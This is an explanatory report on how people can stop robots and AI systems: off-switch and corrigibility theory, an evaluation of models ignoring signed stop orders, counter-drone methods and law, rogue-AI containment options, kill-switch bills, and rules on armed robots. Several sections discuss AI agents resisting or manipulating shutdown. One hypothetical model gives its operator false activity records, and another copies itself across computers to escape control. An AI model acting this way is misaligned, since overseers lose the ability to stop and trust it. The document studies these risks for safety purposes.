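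Sometimes a robot should ignore a human's attempt to switch it off. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. But the same reasoning applies to adults once the machine is more reliable than they are. A robot that is rightly 95% sure of its decision would also bypass a supervisor who errs 10% of the time. In the game, people therefore keep control only while their judgement is good enough, but they would probably want to keep the switch for longer than that.

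Ryan Carey's criticism is more damaging. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), he shows that a robot with a mistaken model of what people value may not obey a shutdown command. If the robot in the example above gives no probability to the action being bad, it concludes only that the human is making a mistake when she reaches for the switch. Carey points out that a shutdown button is meant for situations where every other assurance has failed. A switch that works only if the robot has a good model of human values is least reliable in those situations.

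The result holds less reliably in later versions of the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to learn the human's preferences from what she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side information that the other lacks, and finds that telling either side more can make the robot defer more or less often. A designer therefore can't assume that better sensors will make a robot easier to stop.

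The original game also has only one decision, and the robot can learn only from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself. They also assume that the robot already aims to do what is good for the human, which is a large part of what developers are still trying to achieve.

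### Interruptions that don't teach the wrong lesson

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked on a narrower problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A robot that learns from rewards may learn to avoid places where people stop it, even if it doesn't know what an off switch is. Suppose a delivery through a market is worth 10 and one through a side street is worth 6, but the operator halts half the market trips, and a halted trip is worth nothing. The market trips then average 5, so the robot learns to take the side street and ends up avoiding the operator.

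Orseau and Armstrong treat the halt as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour. They prove that certain learning methods, called off-policy methods, can still learn what would have been best without interruptions, as long as interruptions aren't too frequent. A robot using such a method would keep valuing the market route at 10.

Their proof is about how interruptions affect learning. It doesn't show that a robot that understands the switch would leave it alone. It is also less relevant to a robot whose model finished training before the customer bought it, because that robot doesn't learn from being stopped.

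### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its overseers correct it or switch it off. Thorstad lists four conditions for it, which Nate Soares and colleagues set out in *Corrigibility* (2015). The AI must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and must preserve people's ability to correct it as the system changes.

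Soares and colleagues examined whether a designer could meet these conditions by making the AI indifferent to shutdown. If a robot expects a value of 10 from continuing and 0 from shutdown, the designer adds a bonus of 10 for shutdown. The robot then gains nothing by pressing the shutdown button or by keeping people from pressing it.

An indifferent robot has no reason to look after the button either. If the button's cable frays, the robot gains nothing by repairing it, and if the button blocks its path, the robot may knock it off the wall. So indifference helps with the first condition but not the third. Carey couldn't find a satisfactory way to build it into his version of the game, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem.

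### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley asks for less than full corrigibility. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest why even this is hard.

Under the conditions of the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 4, and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone is then worth 7. If interfering cuts the chance to 10%, interfering is worth 9.4. The agent has a reason to influence the button unless it values continuing and shutdown equally.

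According to the second theorem, such ties are rare for an agent that can tell good outcomes from slightly better ones, as a useful agent must. According to the third, a patient agent will accept a loss now to influence the button later. If the agent discounts the future by 10% per step, a gain of 100 ten steps away is worth about 35 today. At 1% per step it is worth about 90, so the agent would accept a much larger loss to protect it. People want robots that can plan ahead, but the patience this requires also gives a robot more reason to influence the button.

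One condition of the first theorem is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad thinks a well-trained AI might well care about tampering. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI might prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop because it values obedience or because the request suggests that something is wrong.

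Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, agrees that developers should train AI to be averse to resisting shutdown, but doubts that they can rely on this because resistance is hard to define. The definition would have to cover a robot that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not one that avoids it by doing good work. He wants a simpler rule as an additional safeguard.

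Under Thornley's rule, the agent has preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. A delivery robot would prefer delivering five parcels by noon to delivering three by noon. But it would have no preference between delivering five by noon and then being shut down, and delivering twenty by evening, so it would choose between them at random. The same would be true of three by noon and twenty by evening. Ordinary scores can't represent these preferences, because if the five-parcel and three-parcel options each had the same score as the twenty-parcel option, they would have the same score as each other. Thornley argues that agents can nevertheless have such incomplete preferences, and that with some further conditions they act as if they couldn't affect when shutdown comes, and so have no reason to resist it.

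To train this, developers give an agent less reward if it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues tested the method on simple agents that move around a grid. The agents learned to pursue their goals well while varying how long they ran. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since extended the work to language models in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. Moving around a grid is much simpler than controlling a humanoid on a staircase, so the grid results are only early evidence.

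Thorstad's main objection is that the rule makes agents less useful. In one grid, an agent can collect more coins if it first spends time extending its run. An ordinary agent does this, but Thornley's agent chooses at random between the short and long runs, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. If a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a robot trained this way might not recharge, and its maker would have to add a separate rule to make it do so. Few people would accept this inefficiency in a vacuum cleaner, but it might be acceptable in an armed robot, where predictable shutdown matters more than efficiency.

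The proposal also doesn't make an agent's goals harmless. Thornley deliberately uses the example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It lets people switch it off, but keeps making paperclips until they do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects his work with the off-switch game by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a more general game in which an AI assists a human. That helps with the theory, but someone still has to train a robot that fits it.

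### Whose order should it obey?

A robot that accepts shutdown also needs to know who may order it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on software tasks and let them check whether a stop order carried a valid digital signature. The models failed to comply with 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of genuine orders in three sets of tasks. Most models did better than these overall rates, but one openly released model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply 11.7% of the time in the hardest set. The rocket rule described earlier allowed a failure rate of 0.1%. The models weren't directing robots, and failing to comply often meant carrying on with the work. Even so, asking a model to stop is a poor substitute for a shutdown mechanism that bypasses it.

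The models did worse without the signature check. In the hardest set, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance rate rose from 0% to 23%. Some models made the opposite mistake and obeyed people who had no authority, a weakness that would let a burglar stop a security robot. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 26 of 32 unauthorised stop orders, while Qwen complied with none. The sample is small, but Biyani and colleagues found that the models most willing to obey genuine orders were also the easiest to stop with false ones.

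A robot that perfectly obeyed the right operator could still be misused. In the off-switch game, the robot does whatever is best for one human. If she values a successful attack on someone at +10, the robot still defers to her, as the theorem predicts. A corrigible robot lets its overseer correct it, so an overseer planning an attack could remove its refusals. Corrigibility protects people from an AI that acts against its operator's wishes, but it can make the robot a better weapon for an operator who means harm.

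A designer can treat orders to stop differently from orders to act. A robot might take tasks only from its owner but accept an order to stop from its maker or the police as well. Each additional person who can stop the robot could abuse that power or lose the key, so the list can't be very long. But it needs to include someone besides the owner, because an owner who sends a robot to attack his neighbour won't switch it off himself.

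## How can others stop a machine when its operator will not?

If an owner refuses to switch off his machine, the police officers, guards or soldiers who have to stop it usually don't have the keys needed to send its stop signal. Persuading the maker to disable it remotely may take hours. Responders often have to detect the machine, identify it, decide whether to act and stop it within two minutes.

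### Where the time goes

Suppose a radar picks up a small drone 1.5 kilometres from a stadium, flying towards it at 15 metres a second. The defenders have 100 seconds to stop it. If they need 10 seconds to confirm that the object isn't a bird, 30 to identify it, 30 to get a decision from their commander and 15 to bring it down, they stop it 225 metres short of the stadium. If the drone flies twice as fast, it arrives after 50 seconds, while the commander is still deciding.

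Better equipment mainly speeds up detecting and stopping a drone. The steps in between are harder to speed up, because radar can't show whether a drone carries a camera or a bomb. Most drones near a big event belong to careless people. Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026) reports that the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones around the American venues by 15 July, and that its director said there were no major security incidents in the whole tournament. Assuming that every drone was harmless would have been right almost every time, but one mistake could have killed many people.

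Governments can make it easier to decide whether to stop a drone by restricting the airspace in advance. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Successful Counter-Drone Efforts Helped Keep Millions of Fans Safe* (2026), the FAA imposed nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions for the tournament, and officials treated every unauthorised drone as a potential threat. Inside a restricted zone, an officer only has to establish that a drone has no permission to be there, which is much easier than establishing what its pilot intends.

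### Cutting the signals

A radio jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can't receive its pilot's commands. The drone then does what it was programmed to do when it loses its link. False navigation signals imitate those of satellites and make the drone miscalculate its position. A third kind of equipment takes over the radio link. FedScoop's *FBI, DHS emphasize no-drone zones as World Cup kicks off* (2026) describes a product from Sentrycs, a subsidiary of Ondas, that lets police take control of an unauthorised drone and land it. This is useful above a crowd because the drone comes down under control.

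All three methods work only if the machine relies on a signal from outside. Jamming does little against terminal guidance, and false satellite signals don't mislead a drone that navigates by camera. As machines become more autonomous, defenders therefore lose their least forceful options first. This affects armies more than police, since most shop-bought drones still depend on a radio link or satellite navigation.

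### Stopping the machine itself

Physical methods work whether or not anyone is steering the machine. FedScoop reports that the company Fortem, which won a multimillion-dollar contract from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in February 2026, makes a drone that fires expanding nets at other drones. Other interceptors ram their target or explode beside it. Guns are cheap and familiar, but a small drone is hard to hit. A laser has to be held on one spot for a few seconds until the heat makes something fail, and it works badly in fog. High-power microwaves disrupt or burn out the electronics, and one pulse can affect every drone in the beam.

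Ukraine's 55% success rate against Russian jet drones, mentioned earlier, is a better guide to what a well-equipped defender can expect than recent demonstrations of anti-drone weapons. In August 2025 the American company Epirus disabled 49 drones with a single microwave pulse at a site in Indiana. In November, Britain's defence ministry said that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour. The makers and buyers of these weapons ran the tests in conditions they chose, whereas Ukraine's figure comes from a war in which the attacker keeps adapting.

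### What a shot costs, and how many drones it can stop

Published prices differ enormously. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that half of all shots succeed.

| Defence | Approximate price of one shot | Cost per drone stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | $4 million | $8 million |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| DragonFire laser | £10 ($13) | $26 |
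| British radio-frequency weapon, similar to microwaves | 10 pence ($0.13) | $0.26 |

A common estimate for the price of a Shahed attack drone is $35,000. Stopping one with Patriot missiles would cost about $8 million, or 230 times as much as the drone, while using interceptor drones would cost about $5,000. Even that is ten times the price of a $500 quadcopter. These ratios matter to an army that faces thousands of drones a month, but a police force that can keep a bomb out of a stadium for $5,000 has spent the money well, whatever the attacker paid.

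The prices for the laser and the radio weapon are misleadingly low because they leave out the equipment. Britain signed a DragonFire contract worth £316 million in 2025. If the navy used those lasers to destroy 1,000 drones, destroying each drone would have cost £316,000, plus £10 a shot.

A laser can run out of time when many drones attack at once, even if each shot is cheap. Suppose a laser reaches two kilometres, needs five seconds to destroy a drone and two more to aim at the next, and the drones approach at 20 metres a second. The laser has 100 seconds, enough to destroy 14 drones. If 30 arrive together, 16 get through. Microwave weapons could stop many at once, but usually over a shorter distance.

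Defenders therefore combine methods. If two layers each independently stop 80% of drones, an average of 1.2 out of 30 get past both, or 12 out of 300. Real layers are rarely independent, though, because they often share a radar, and a drone that the radar misses will pass both.

### Who may act in the United States

For years, American police could do little about a suspicious drone except watch it. Fox Rothschild's *counter drone technology coming to your town* (2026) explains that intercepting a drone's signals could break the Wiretap Act, and bringing it down could break a law against destroying aircraft. Only a few federal agencies had clear permission to do either.

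The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, exempts trained state, local and tribal police from those laws in certain circumstances. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* reports that the act covers prison agencies as well as police, and lets both track, seize, disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat. The act also extended federal agencies' powers through 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026). It does not give these powers to stadium owners or private guards.

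Jamming remains contentious. The Justice Department and DHS issued an interim rule for local counter-drone work on 1 July 2026, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the radio spectrum, took its own action the next day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the wireless industry's association, has challenged the commission staff's interpretation of the jamming rules. CTIA's members have a commercial interest in avoiding interference, but jamming near a stadium could also stop people from phoning for an ambulance.

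The World Cup was the first big test of the new powers. Halfway through, the authorities had detected 1,139 drones, neutralised more than 300 and seized more than 500, according to Gulf News' *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup* (2026). A White House official said that they had neutralised the drones without force, but did not say how. Since they seized about 200 more drones than they neutralised, officers presumably got many of them by approaching the pilots. The Transportation Department had envisaged using ground teams as well as electronics, but approaching pilots also works less well against autonomous drones, which may have no pilot nearby.

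By the end, the FBI had seized more than 700 drones. The federal government had given the host states and Washington, D.C., $250 million for counter-drone work, or about $357,000 for each drone seized. That figure overstates the cost of stopping each drone, because much of the equipment will be used again at later events and its presence will have deterred some pilots from flying.

We can learn little from these figures about a determined attack, because careless pilots don't resist. The most serious case that summer was an alleged plot to launch drones with explosives near a martial arts event at the White House. The FBI said it foiled the plan, which is the best outcome for a defender because nobody then has to shoot down drones above a crowd.

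### Europe after the airport closures

On 22 September 2025, drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for almost four hours. Munich's airport stopped flights in early October, and Brussels' airport did so in November. Denmark banned civilian drone flights for a week while it hosted European leaders. The ban made identification easier, as in the American no-drone zones. In October the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down, and the European Commission proposed a shared network of sensors and interceptors that should be fully working by the end of 2027.

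These measures respond to a real weakness, but European officials never confirmed that many of that autumn's sightings were drones. A witness's report of lights in the sky can be enough to close a runway. Interceptors won't help with false alarms, but better sensors could let an airport reopen after ten minutes instead of four hours.

### Danger to bystanders and other aircraft

A drone that is shot down still falls to the ground, possibly with its explosive intact, and so does any missile or shot that misses it. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, allied jets shot some down, and the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki was wrecked. Polish newspapers reported that a missile from a Polish fighter jet caused the damage.

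Airliners are at greater risk still. In December 2024, Russian air defences responding to a Ukrainian drone attack damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. Electronic methods can also interfere with aircraft. In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan airport received false collision warnings, and Senator Ted Cruz later blamed nearby counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the navy.

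Stopping a machine has to be less risky than waiting, and that depends heavily on where the machine is. A gun may be the best way to stop a drone over an empty field, but if a commander suspects that a drone above a full stadium is only filming, leaving it alone may do less harm.

### Robots on the ground

Far fewer defences exist against a hostile robot dog or humanoid than against a drone. The SAFER SKIES Act concerns aircraft, and so do the training centre, the grants and most of the equipment. A radar that searches an empty sky for moving objects would detect too many in a shopping street to single out a robot among people, prams and perhaps other robots. If a guard first notices the robot 50 metres away and it runs at him at 20 kilometres an hour, he has nine seconds to stop it.

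Ground robots have weaknesses that drones lack. They can't fly over walls, and a locked door stops any robot that can't open it. Police also don't need an exemption from aircraft law to shoot one. In March 2024, a man barricaded in a house in Massachusetts shot a police robot dog three times with a rifle. The damage cut off its communications, but that might not stop a robot that was working by itself.

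Existing street barriers help mainly against vehicles. A row of bollards can stop a lorry, but a robot dog can walk between them. Since July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes of an emergency message. This is useful at a fire, but it works only if the company still controls its cars. If robots with useful hands become common, cities will need a better way to stop them than shooting them with a rifle, and there is little sign that anyone is building one.

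### An AI that runs on many computers

In the worst case, an AI that no one controls has copied itself to computers around the world and directs machines from there. There is no operator to arrest, and officials may not realise this at first. *Infinite Potential* reports that one of the main needs of participants in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise was to work out who was behind a simulated global cyberattack.

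In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme responses. He chose ones that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would receive about 50 volts, and many data centres may offer similar protection. A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about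 150.

The pulses could wreck power grids, telephone networks and the computers that people would need to fight back, while shielded robots and stored backups might survive. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. That conclusion seems too mild, because the option would almost certainly hurt people more than it hurt the AI.

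Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still severe, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and factories depend on it. The internet is also designed to survive failures. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, in addition to satellites and private networks. Disabling the systems that route data and look up addresses would need the cooperation of many organisations, several of them abroad, and a capable AI might be able to navigate the network without those systems. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from each computer without using the internet to organise the work.

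The last option is software that fights the AI. One version would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the AI needs. Another would hunt for copies of the AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work, partly because the hunter could openly use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. However, tight restrictions on the hunter may cause it to lose to an AI that has none, and removing them may turn the hunter into a second rogue AI. Nobody has built such a tool, so it looks better than the other two options largely because its failures are still unknown.

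Vermeer suggests that the three could be used together, but doubts that even this would be enough. He puts more weight on prevention and on agreements made with other countries before a crisis. His pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread across the world. He deliberately left out local measures that might work earlier, such as cutting the power to particular data centres.

### Emergency powers over data centres

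In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that American officials could not lawfully cut an AI's electricity fast enough. They give the example of a firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. The model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false records of its activity. The developer cannot switch the model off because it does not control the firm's copy.

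Officials could ask the firm to disconnect the system, order the data centre to shut down, or force network companies to block it, and cut the electricity only if all that failed. Colgan and colleagues expect a court order to be the realistic route if companies refuse, but courts take time. Cutting the electricity may not stop the system immediately, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the AI can move to other computers faster than officials can find it, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

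Two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The bill would let homeland security officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could first demand a smaller step, such as disabling one ability or reducing computing power. Triggers include an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

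A bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI system. A company at that threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. A company that earned $50 billion a year would lose about 15% of its daily revenue, which it might accept for a few days.

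The bill has a large gap for robots. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that a company offers to outside users as an online service. It could cover the model behind a fleet of cloud-run humanoids, but not the small onboard models in today's attack drones or a downloaded copy of a model.

In May 2026, British MPs proposed broader powers in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would have let a minister close data centres in an emergency and required operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. These requirements partly address Colgan and colleagues' complaint that current proposals concentrate on who decides and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The amendment also promised operators as much notice as possible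 and a chance to go to the High Court, which would protect them from a rash minister but could use up the time the power was meant to save.

The UK government rejected a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September, after a similar attempt in the House of Lords. The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good objection to a national switch for all AI, but a weaker one to the power to close one British data centre from which an AI is attacking British hospitals, because even a few hours' interruption could help the hospitals recover.

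An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes a more practical objection in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so he would rather cancel one system's passwords and network access than shut everything down. He is surely right about ordinary failures, but his approach requires a complete list of what the AI can access. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the AI has created credentials that nobody knows about.

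In October the British government introduced its own amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That month, in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, criticised the government's wider plans because they included no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. An Australian bill would require shutdown mechanisms in certain advanced systems, but an independent MP introduced it, and Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* (2026) reports that parliament has not scheduled further debate.

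## Who may build, arm, sell and export such machines?

Emergency powers help only after a machine has become dangerous, but governments can act earlier by restricting what people do with robots. In most countries anyone may build an unarmed robot without permission. Restrictions begin when somebody arms it, sells it, takes it across a border or uses it in public.

### The makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Mondaq lists them as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised not to help others do it, to look into customers' plans where possible, and to explore technical features that would make misuse harder. They did not object to technology that governments already used for defence and policing. The letter set no penalty for breaking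 the promise and did not appoint anyone to check that the companies kept it.

No signer appears to have sold an armed robot since then, but some of their customers have added weapons. In 2023 American marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that looked like a Unitree Go1. Press reports identified the armed robot dog at the Chinese army's 2024 exercise with Cambodia as a Unitree, though the company has denied selling to the army. Both forces could have bought the robots from a dealer.

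The Pentagon has since put Unitree on its list of firms with ties to the Chinese military, a claim Beijing rejects, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Bans Foreign-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China Over National Security* (2026). A company can have such ties without arming anything, so the listing doesn't prove that Unitree broke its pledge, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept it. The pledge also has no effect on companies that want to sell armed robots, since they had no reason to sign. Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog carried the rifle at the 2021 trade show, was not among the six signatories.

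### Making it a crime to arm a robot

In 2015 a Connecticut teenager posted a video of a home-made drone firing a handgun, and the local police could find no state law he had broken. Congress closed part of this gap in 2018 by banning people from operating a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without FAA permission. Violators can be fined up to $25,000. Some states, including Wisconsin and Oregon, have made operating an armed drone a crime.

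These laws cover aircraft, so they don't apply to a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Gun laws may not cover it well either. Massachusetts, for example, requires a licence to possess a firearm (Massachusetts Legislature, *Bill Summary*, 2025), but that licence concerns the person who has the gun rather than the machine that carries it.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot with a weapon mounted on it. The bill covers any device that can move and works at a distance from its operator, whether it responds to commands or to its own sensors. Including remote-controlled machines is sensible, because people steered most of the armed drones and robots described earlier.

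A first offence would carry between 18 months and five years in custody, and nobody could get parole or a suspended sentence before serving 18 months. A fourth offence would carry 10 to 15 years. The bill would also punish people who use a robot, even an unarmed one, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. It would also allow victims to sue.

The bill defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten or injure people, so a driverless car that somebody uses as a ram would probably not count as one. This gap matters little because ordinary criminal law already covers driving into a crowd.

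The American military, the state's National Guard and defence companies working within their contracts would be exempt. The attorney general could grant waivers for research into preventing weaponisation, and for education and entertainment. A film company could therefore apply for a waiver to put a gun on a robot, but a farmer could not get one for shooting wild pigs.

### What police may do with an armed robot

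Under H.5444, police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Mondaq summarises the second exception as covering emergencies with imminent threats, which is broader than the bill's wording. A robot could blow open a door to reach a hostage, but the exception doesn't mention using a weapon on a person. The Dallas police, who killed a gunman with a robot-delivered explosive in 2016, would probably have broken this law if it had applied to them.

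Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property whenever an officer would need a warrant to enter. They would also have to report every use, and the state would publish the reports each year. The training exception seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training exception itself, and bomb disposal is in clause (i).

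The police exceptions are politically the hardest part of such a law. Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict police too much, Mondaq reports. In 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

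### Whether the bill passed

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and the bill went to the Senate's budget committee the next day, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). It was still in committee at the end of August and has apparently not become law.

Under new rules, bills had to be in a conference committee, where the two chambers settle their differences, by 31 July, and the session ends on 5 January 2027, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). A bill that the Senate hasn't passed can't be in conference by itself. Mondaq suggested in June that legislators could add it to a larger economic development bill, and negotiators were still working on such a bill in mid-November. If they don't include it and the Senate doesn't act, the sponsors, who introduced the first version in 2023, will have to start again, as they have before.

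Supporters of the Massachusetts weaponized drone bill point to two foiled attacks, reported in Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). In November 2024, authorities arrested a Tennessee man who was preparing to attack an energy substation with a drone carrying a bomb. In May 2026, a court sentenced an Arizona teenager for planning to bomb a Pride parade with a drone. Michael Day, who chairs the House judiciary committee, argues in Winchester News (2026) that Massachusetts shouldn't wait for a tragedy.

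The cases are good evidence that people want to do this, but weaker evidence that the bill is necessary. In both, the authorities could act under existing law because they had evidence of a planned bombing. The bill would help more where police find an armed robot but can't show what its owner meant to do with it.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

Governments can also control which robots shops may sell. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new models of foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices". Most electronic devices need this authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States (FCC, 2026), so the decision works as an import ban on new models. Shops may still sell models that the FCC approved earlier, and owners may keep using them. The decision does not affect purchases by the federal government.

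The definition is broad. According to CAICT's *FCC issues ban on foreign-made advanced robots and power inverters*, it covers devices that meet all of these conditions:

- They move on the ground and work at a distance from their operator.
- They weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- They have sensors, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for tasks such as navigation or remote control.

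Internet-connected cars, medical devices and robots fixed in place are exempt. Drones have had their own entry on the FCC's Covered List since December 2025. The Chinese law firm Han Kun notes in *准入式贸易管控* (2026) that robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers may fall under the ban. The FCC has confirmed that warehouse vehicles may be covered even if they follow predefined paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC clarifies Covered List for power inverters and advanced robotic devices*.

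China's export controls use thresholds for speed, range and climbing ability. The American definition has none of these, but it fits the FCC's published reasons. The security agencies behind the decision warned that foreign robots could collect data for spies, that outsiders could take control of them, and that the country could come to depend on foreign suppliers. A vacuum cleaner with a camera, for example, can map a bedroom even though it can do little physical harm. The published reasons don't include the risk of buyers arming their own robots.

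A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it meets the American government's standard for a domestic product. Han Kun explains that the robot generally has to be made in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the total cost of its parts, rising to 75% in 2029. A robot built in Boston with 60% American parts by cost could therefore count as foreign. Some off-the-shelf goods are exempt from the parts test, but it is unclear how the FCC will apply this exemption.

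A manufacturer can ask the Department of War (the Pentagon) for an exemption. It must disclose its owners and suppliers and present a funded plan and timeline for moving production to the United States. Han Kun describes the process as closer to manufacturing commitments than to a technical security review. That seems fair, because relocating production doesn't make a robot's software harder to hack.

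The ban also protects American companies from cheaper competitors, Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li told Asharq Al-Awsat. He doubts it will slow China's humanoid industry much. China presents its technology as an opportunity for the world rather than a threat. Han Kun reports that China's commerce ministry has responded to American measures with its own, including the country's first national security investigation into foreign trade.

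### A narrower bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) would restrict purchases that the FCC did not. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced it on 26 March. The bill would stop federal agencies from buying ground robots made by companies based in, or controlled by, China or a few other rival countries. A year after it became law, agencies would also have to stop using such robots, and nobody could buy or operate them with federal money, so a town police department could no longer use a federal grant to buy a Chinese robot dog.

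Four departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, could make exceptions in the national interest. They could buy a robot for purposes such as research or counter-terrorism, or use one that can no longer exchange data with its maker and poses no cybersecurity risk. As of June, the bill had not moved beyond its introduction, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB4235* (2026).

### Is the country of origin a good guide to danger?

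Knowing where a robot was made barely helps a regulator predict whether its buyer will arm it. American and Chinese robot dogs can both carry a bomb. A ban based on origin could make attacks with armed robots slightly harder by keeping cheap new models off the market, but attackers could still buy older ones.

A machine's country of origin matters more for the risk of a takeover, because the manufacturer may have remote access, as Yutong did to the bus in Oslo. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, so a Chinese manufacturer might be unable to refuse an order to misuse that access. This worry is reasonable, although nobody has shown that a manufacturer has turned a fleet of robots against its owners.

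But the FCC notice explicitly identifies the robots it covers by where they are produced, not by company. A Chinese-owned factory in Texas could therefore pass if it used enough American parts, while ANYbotics, a Swiss company that signed the pledge, would need an exemption for a new model built in Zurich. Conventus Law likewise warns companies to expect scrutiny of products made in allied countries. The Senate bill comes closer to addressing the stated worry because it is based on who owns and controls the manufacturer.

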